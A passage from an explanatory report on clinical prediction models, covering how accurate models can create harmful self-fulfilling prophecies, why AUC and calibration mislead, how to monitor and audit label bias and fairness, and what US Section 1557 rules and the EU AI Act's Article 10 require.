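Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still rank them as well as before, or better. Their main example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

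With invented numbers, and 100 patients of each kind, the result might be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the new policy has widened the difference in survival between the two kinds of patient.

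A useful model, by contrast, can appear to get worse once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated none of them. They now treat the high-risk patients, whose risk falls to 15%. The number of heart attacks falls from 50 to 25, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

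Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Who gets treated under the model | Policy before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
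| High-risk patients | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table holds only when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the earlier policy treated everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using it to check whether an existing model has already done harm, not to approve a new one. In their simulations, harmful models arose without unusually strong treatment effects, and the AUC of some of these models rose by more than 0.1.

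When treatment helps every kind of patient, the main danger is using a model to reserve treatment for those with a good outlook. Withdrawing treatment from the others then always worsens their outcomes, but it never lowers the model's AUC and may raise it. A group whose past care was poor is in this situation. The model correctly predicts worse outcomes for its members, the hospital gives scarce treatment to other patients, and the next records confirm the prediction.

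In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal the change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment made no difference. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment therefore had no effect on outcomes. Poor calibration after deployment shows that something changed, but the model could have harmed patients, helped them, or been used on a different mix of patients.

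The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which can hide the harm. A model retrained on the centre's new records would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would be well calibrated, and the centre would have even less reason to treat them.

### Monitoring patients as well as predictions

A hospital therefore needs to monitor testing, treatment and outcomes in each group, along with the model's accuracy. A drop in tests among low-scored patients from group B would have exposed the loop in the example, even as measured sensitivity rose. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency mentions monitoring but seems to focus on predictive performance.

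Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is better than looking only at accuracy, but outcomes can also change for other reasons, such as new staffing or drugs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns which caregivers can use the model. The difference in patients' average outcomes shows whether the model helps. To assess fairness, the trial would also have to compare outcomes within each patient group, which takes more patients. It would need an outcome that the hospital measures equally well for everyone. If the trial counted recorded diagnoses, a model that led doctors to test more people could seem to increase disease because they would find more cases.

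#### Testing some low-scored patients at random

Testing a random sample of patients before deployment can reveal missed cases. If the hospital continues this testing after deployment, it also learns about patients who would otherwise go untested because of the model. It can use the results to monitor the model and, with suitable weights, to retrain it.

Whether a hospital may offer a test at random depends on the risk to the patient. A blood test gives a low-scored patient extra care and may find a disease that doctors would have missed. Threading a catheter into the heart's arteries just to check a low score would expose many healthy people to a serious procedure. Patients need to know why the hospital is offering the test and be free to refuse it, and the hospital must be able to treat whatever the test finds. If tests are scarce, each one given at random means that someone with a higher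 score goes without, which is easier to justify when there is good reason to distrust the scores.

Randomly withholding a treatment is much harder to defend. A hospital should not deny patients an effective drug to learn what happens without it. Random allocation is acceptable when doctors don't know which option is better, and it may be fair when patients with equal claims outnumber the available places.

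Hospitals that can't randomise have a weaker option. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. To do this, a hospital has to record each score, whether a clinician saw it, and what they did next. The approach leaves less data to learn from, particularly if staff follow the model in nearly every case. The patients whom doctors treated anyway may also have looked healthier than the rest, so a hospital can't assume that the others would have had the same results.

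### What to report about the label

Someone deciding whether to use a model needs enough information to judge the label separately from the predictions. A report on the label should include:

- the decision that the score will inform, the true outcome, and the reason for using the recorded label in its place
- who recorded the label and how, for example from a blood test, a billing code or a clinician's judgement
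- how often doctors tested each group, and how the data count untested patients
- treatments that could have changed the outcome
- outside evidence about the label, with the number of verified cases in each group and confidence intervals
- any corrections to the labels, and the assumptions behind them
- how large the errors in the label would have to be to overturn the fairness result
- uses for which the developer has no evidence, such as choosing patients for scarce treatment

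Existing guidelines cover parts of this list. STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations on health datasets, 18 of them about documentation, developed with input from more than 350 people from 58 countries. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) explain that bias can arise when errors or missing data differ between groups, or when discrimination distorts the setting that the data come from. This description covers label bias. They also note that some labels are objective measurements and others are subjective assessments. They add that a description of where data came from should usually include how the health system is funded and who can access it. A reader needs those facts to judge a label such as the cost of care.

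Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. Funders and regulators can choose to make them mandatory. A developer who can't meet one of them should explain why and treat the gap as a possible cause of harm.

PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge whether a study of a prediction model is reliable. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied the tool, counts 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it. They cover four areas, including the outcome. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the outcome questions deal with how and when researchers defined and measured the outcome. A reviewer could use them to object that doctors tested one group less often.

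TRIPOD+AI (2024) sets out the minimum that a paper on a prediction model should report. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found that TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together both treat fairness cautiously and give few specifics. Developers will probably have to go beyond these guidelines to report how wrong the labels would need to be to change a result.

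### What published audits measure

For a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos and colleagues screened 820 records and found 42 papers describing 63 fairness metrics for clinical prediction models. Forty-eight of the metrics depend on the recorded outcomes. Only 19 were designed for healthcare, and only one measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm.

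These numbers describe the tools available, not how often researchers use them. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found a similar pattern in use. Of the group fairness assessments it reviewed, 67.6% compared model performance, while 30.8% compared how often each group got a positive prediction. Very few examined calibration. Rountree and Lin found no fairness metrics at all in the articles they reviewed, and only 26% of those on cardiovascular disease and 9% of those on COVID-19 used separate models for women and men.

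Where the labels may reflect unequal care, Matos and colleagues recommend metrics that don't use the label, such as a comparison of selection rates. They suggest that such a metric might have exposed the bias in the 2019 cost model earlier. But a simple comparison of selection rates would have made the model seem to favour Black patients, who made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic selection. The bias appears only when an auditor compares equally ill patients.

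Matos and colleagues also discuss a metric that could do this, conditional statistical parity. It compares selection rates among patients who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their other illnesses. It does not use the training label, but it needs a trustworthy measure of those illnesses.

The one metric of clinical utility is subgroup net benefit:

*net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w*

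Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model doesn't flag, and *w* is the odds at the chosen threshold. If a hospital acts when the predicted risk reaches 10%, *w* is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case.

Matos and colleagues recommend net benefit when the threshold has a clear clinical rationale, because it takes account of what the decision is worth to patients. But net benefit also depends on the label. Suppose a model flags all 200 ill patients in A, all 200 in B, and nobody else, but the records contain only 180 of those cases in A and 120 in B. The true net benefit is 200 per 1,000 patients in both groups. An auditor who uses the records would calculate 178 in A and 111 in B, and might conclude that the model is much less useful for B.

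The review also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, although some groups are small. They usually examine sex, age and race separately, which can hide problems for older Black women, for example. Performance can also change after deployment, and a single audit beforehand would miss this. Matos and colleagues describe a study of US veterans' hospitals in which a model that predicted pneumonia after surgery lost accuracy over ten years, more so for Black patients than for white patients.

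### What US and EU law require

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces, extends this ban to discrimination through decision support tools. According to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the rule covers tools for assessing patients' health, recommending care and determining eligibility, but not tools for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding.

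Section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires hospitals and other covered organisations to:

- make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools

The duty to identify tools is a continuing one, but McDermott notes that the government has not said how often organisations must check.

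In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. The section on decision support tools is not among the affected provisions listed in the government's notice in the Federal Register (2026). In June 2026, HHS (2026), the US health department, confirmed that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

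The US rule does not require a hospital to check the outcome label. The hospital's duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, but the racial bias in the 2019 model came from its label, and race was not an input. A similar model that used age or sex would still be covered, so the hospital would have to make reasonable efforts against discrimination from its use. The wording does not limit those efforts to discrimination by age or sex. The rule's general ban on discrimination also applies whatever the inputs are. A hospital could choose to compare the label with outside evidence, which could help it show that it had made a reasonable effort.

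Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act deals more directly with training data. When the Act was adopted in 2024, this article was due to apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check which date is now in force.

Article 10 requires developers to keep track of where their data came from and how they labelled them. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the testing loop between groups A and B. Because Article 10 also covers assumptions about what the data should measure, a developer who used cost in place of illness would have to state that assumption. However, Article 10 does not prescribe a test of the label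 against outside evidence.
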